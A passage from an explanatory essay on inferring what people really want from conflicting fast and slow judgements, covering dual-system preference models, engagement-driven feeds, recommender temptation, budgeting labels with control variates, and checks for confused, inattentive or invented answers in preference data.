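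If the dieter chooses today what to eat tomorrow, the donut is less tempting because system 1 gives less weight to the future than system 2 does. Peysakhovich multiplies rewards one period away by a discount factor for each system. With factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the dieter would commit to kale as long as ψ is below 3.3, so someone with ψ = 3 eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow.

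Peysakhovich tested what an AI would learn from a person whose fast system 1 likes donuts but whose slow system 2 does not, using simulated walks on a grid that contained a donut and some kale. A standard method, which assumes that people pursue one consistent goal, inferred that the person likes donuts. A method that models both systems correctly inferred that only system 1 does. But even the two-system method could go wrong if it made a false assumption about whether system 1 anticipates system 2's future choices.

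We can use the same numbers for the $4 game. Under the social heuristics hypothesis, system 1 favours contributing and system 2 favours keeping the money, so contributing takes the place of the donut. Suppose hurry raises ψ from 1 to 3. Without hurry, the player values keeping the money at 0 and contributing at −1, so they keep it. Hurry lowers the value of keeping to −2 and leaves contributing at −1, so the player contributes.

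With enough choices made at different speeds, a developer who trusts the model could estimate both sets of rewards, but the estimates would not show which set the AI should serve. To judge whether an intervention helps someone, Peysakhovich has to assume that system 2's reward is the person's true one. An AI built on that assumption would help the player keep the money. Under the self-control view, system 2's reward favors contributing, so the same AI would help the player contribute.

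### Crisps, salad and surveys

A host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest keeps eating them may make the guest worse off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this comparison in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to explain why people can spend hours on a website and regret it. Designers who only want a platform's users to be happy can still harm them by assuming that people want more of whatever they consume.

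In their model, a user views one post after another. After each post, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. There is also a probability p that system 1 moves on to the next post automatically, whether or not system 2 wants it. Each post that system 2 wants is worth v on average, and each post viewed costs W, the value of doing something else instead. For people who use the platform,

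average posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The table shows three versions of a feed with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Version of the feed | q | p | Average posts viewed | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **Holds reflective interest longer** | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| **Harder to put down** | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

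Both changes increase viewing from five posts to eight. One raises the benefit to the user and the other cuts it by more than half, but a platform that records only the length of visits can't distinguish them. As p increases, the platform would see viewing rise steadily, then drop to zero once p passes about 0.83, because the net benefit becomes negative and the user stops visiting.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using small surveys to interpret large amounts of behaviour. A platform could ask people how long they wanted to stay. If someone wanted to view five posts but viewed eight, the platform could infer that three were unwanted. It could also check whether people are less satisfied after longer visits. Reducing regret can't be the only goal, though, because people who never visit have no visits to regret.

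Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, combine choices with ratings more directly. They assume that both depend on an item's lasting value, which they call enrichment, and its immediate appeal, or temptation, but that ratings give more weight to enrichment. Suppose the weights on enrichment and temptation are 25% and 75% for choices, and 75% and 25% for ratings. If a video has a choice score of 7 and a rating score of 3, then

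0.25 × enrichment + 0.75 × temptation = 7

0.75 × enrichment + 0.25 × temptation = 3.

The solution is an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 9. If we swap the weights, assuming instead that choices reflect enrichment more than ratings do, the same two scores give an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1. Both answers fit the scores equally well, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect.

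In simulations by Anwar and colleagues, recommendations based on both clicks and ratings gave users more enrichment than those based on either alone. The researchers also used real film ratings, but had to simulate the clicks. The simulated users behave as the model assumes, so the results can't show whether real people do.

Each of these four methods has to say which part of a person's behaviour speaks for the person.

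| Method | What the person really wants | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| **Evans and colleagues** | What they would value if delay made no difference | False beliefs, random error and the pull of immediate rewards |
| **Peysakhovich** | System 2's reward | System 1's reward and the cost of overruling it |
| **Kleinberg and colleagues** | The long-run preferences of system 2 | System 1's automatic "one more" |
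| **Anwar and colleagues** | Enrichment, which ratings reflect more than choices do | Temptation |

All four favor the calmer or more distant view. That is easier to accept for donuts and endless scrolling, which many people say they regret, than for cooperation. If hurried players contribute out of sympathy and reflective players work out that they can profit from others' contributions, many people would say the hurried choice better expressed their values.

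### Spending a labelling budget

Once a developer has decided what to measure, statistics can help combine the data. Suppose the target is the average considered judgement of how much of their money players ought to contribute, on a scale from 0 to 100. A slow label, from someone who has had time and information, costs 20 units, and slow labels have a standard deviation of 10 between people. A fast label costs 1 unit, and fast labels have a standard deviation of 20 and are 8 points too high on average. When the same person gives both, the correlation between them is 0.8.

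With 400 units, the developer could buy 20 slow labels. Their average has a standard error of 10/√20 = 2.24 points. The same money would buy 400 fast labels with a standard error of only 20/√400 = 1 point, but their average would still be about 8 points too high. The typical error is

√(8² + 1²) = 8.1 points.

Ten times as many fast labels would only bring this down to 8.0.

A better plan is to get both labels from 15 people, for 15 × 21 = 315 units, and spend the other 85 units on fast labels from 85 more people. This gives 100 fast labels in all. The developer starts with the average slow label from the 15 pairs and adjusts it:

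estimate = slow average of the 15 + 0.4 × (fast average of all 100 − fast average of the 15).

The 0.4 is the slope of a regression that predicts slow labels from fast ones. It equals the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations, or 0.8 × 10/20. Suppose the 15 people average 52 on slow labels and 63 on fast ones, while all 100 average 58 on fast ones. The 15 gave higher fast answers than the full group, so their slow answers are probably a little high too. The estimated slow average for all 100 is 52 + 0.4 × (58 − 63) = 50. The developer doesn't need to know that fast labels are 8 points too high, because that bias is in both fast averages and cancels out.

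If σ is the standard deviation of slow labels, ρ the correlation, n the number of pairs and N the total number of fast labels, the standard error is

σ × √((1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N) = 10 × √(0.36/15 + 0.64/100) = 1.74.

A developer using only slow labels would need 33 of them, costing 660 units, to do as well. Spending the same 400 units on five pairs and 295 extra fast labels would give a larger standard error, 2.72, because five pairs are too few to estimate well how slow answers relate to fast ones.

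The standard error of 1.74 assumes that the developer already knows the slope. Estimating the slope from 15 pairs would raise the standard error to about 1.8 if the answers follow a normal distribution. The correlation matters more, because this plan would do worse than 20 slow labels if the correlation were below about 0.54. The extra fast labels must also come from the same kind of people under the same conditions. If the 85 extra people came from a website whose users give fast answers 10 points higher, the fast average of all 100 would rise by 8.5 points and the estimate by 3.4. The standard error would not reflect this bias.

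The adjustment is a control variate, a cheap measurement that statisticians use to reduce the error in an expensive one. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the idea to several cheap predictors and addresses how best to divide a budget among them. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) uses a cheap automated rating for most cases and pays for an expensive one only when it is worth the cost. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) divides a budget between two kinds of human judgement about AI outputs. All of these methods estimate an average or another summary of a population. That is easier than predicting each person's own slow answer, which was the task in the 2018 dataset of fast and slow judgements.

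These calculations can't justify the choice of target. The 8-point difference counts as bias in the fast labels only because the developer chose considered judgements as the target. If the target were people's first reactions, 400 fast labels would have a typical error of 1 point, and the 20 slow labels would be biased, with a typical error of 8.3 points.

*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this choice with a fictional argument between technology executives. One wants to measure what users do and what they say they most want in the moment. Another wants to minimise the regret users feel after careful reflection. A third prefers the experience of older users or the advice of experts, and points out that someone who regrets a choice might have regretted the alternative even more. More data wouldn't settle the argument,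 because the executives disagree about whose judgement should count.

### A procedure for conflicting answers

A developer should look for ordinary explanations of a conflict between fast and slow answers before treating it as a conflict of values. The checks below start with the easiest.

**Developers can check that people understood the question.** In the $4 game, they can ask which contribution would earn the player the most. It is best to ask before assigning people to hurry or wait, because excluding people who were confused by the deadline would leave different kinds of people in the two groups. If confusion causes the conflict, it should shrink when a new group gets clearer instructions.

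Asking people the same question twice distinguishes firm disagreement from random answers. Suppose researchers ask 100 people whether players should contribute, and half say yes. There may be 50 people firmly on each side, or all 100 may be answering at random. In a second round, people with firm views will all repeat their answers, while people answering at random will repeat them only half the time.

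Including some easy questions helps show whether people change their answers because they aren't paying attention. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions. In the larger of two studies, with 82 people, participants made their usual choice more than 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the answer, but only 86% to 88% of the time on controversial pairs. Someone who wasn't paying attention would have changed their answers on both kinds of pairs. Participants could also go back before confirming a choice, and did so in fewer than 2% of cases, so most of the changes probably weren't accidental.

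Repeating a question over several days can also separate random variation from a change of mind. If answers only vary at random, those from the first and last sessions should agree as much as those from neighbouring sessions. In the larger kidney study, Keswani and colleagues found that the decision rules they fitted to a person's answers agreed less the further apart the sessions were. This suggests that some people's views, or at least their ways of answering, were changing.

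The developer should vary time and the kind of response separately, by randomly assigning people to all four combinations of fast or slow answers and paid choices or stated judgements. There should also be groups with no time rule. The main analysis should include late answers, because excluding them could create a gap between the fast and slow groups through selection alone.

Researchers can ask people for the reasons behind their choices, but they should test those reasons, because people can sincerely explain choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then justified their choice. In 200 cases, the page showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They failed to report the swap 91% of the time. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but praised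 the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate when it was shown as their choice.

Participants saw only one answer when they explained themselves, and they had no stake in the unfamiliar text, so people may be harder to fool about their own money. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat an explanation as a record of how someone decided. The developer should test the explanation by changing the case, as in the example of the donor and the inefficient charity.

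Asking for reasons can also change people's views. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds while reasoning about whether a feature of a kidney patient was relevant. A developer should therefore record the choice before asking for the reason, and keep any revised choice as a separate answer.

The table shows how each problem appears in the data and what to do about it.

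| Problem | How it shows in the data | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **Misunderstanding** | The conflict shrinks when instructions are clearer | Correct it: explain and ask again |
| **Inattention** | People change their answers even to easy questions | Correct it: repeat the question or drop the session |
| **Exclusion of late answers** | The gap appears only after the exclusion | Correct it: count everyone |
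| **Change of mind** | Answers move in one direction and stay there | Ask what changed, and use the later answer if the person learned a relevant fact |
| **Effect of time** | Fast and slow answers of the same kind differ | Condition on time |
| **Effect of the kind of response** | Paid choices and statements differ at the same speed | Condition on the kind of response |
| **Invented reason** | The choice stays the same when the reason no longer applies | Ignore the reason and keep the choice |
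| **Lasting disagreement** | People repeat their own answers but differ from one another | Preserve it |

A reward model's accuracy is not a reliable sign of these problems. Wu trained two reward models of different sizes on public preference data after swapping some of the preferred and rejected answers. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. At 16%, the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers had halved. The larger model's gap halved at 33%.

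Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores erased nearly everything both models had learned, while swapping them on the 30% with the clearest winners did much less damage. People tend to be least consistent about close calls, so errors in real data may fall where they do the most harm. The score gap and a small set of carefully checked comparisons are better warning signs than accuracy.

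Conditioning on context means giving the model the circumstances of each answer as well as the answer itself. If the data records who was hurried, a reward model can learn separate scores for hurried and unhurried people, instead of a pooled score that describes neither group. Someone must still choose which scores the AI should use when it acts. An assistant that gives advice before a large donation might use the unhurried ones.

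Preserving a disagreement means training the AI to represent how opinion is divided. If 60% of people would give a kidney to one patient and 40% to the other, a model that always picks the first patient matches the majority but doesn't show that people disagree. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that fine-tuning made language models agree with people more and express indecision more often, though not always in the right cases. It suggests training models to match the whole distribution of human choices. An AI trained that way could tell a hospital that people are split 60 to 40, but the hospital would still need a rule for deciding who gets the kidney.
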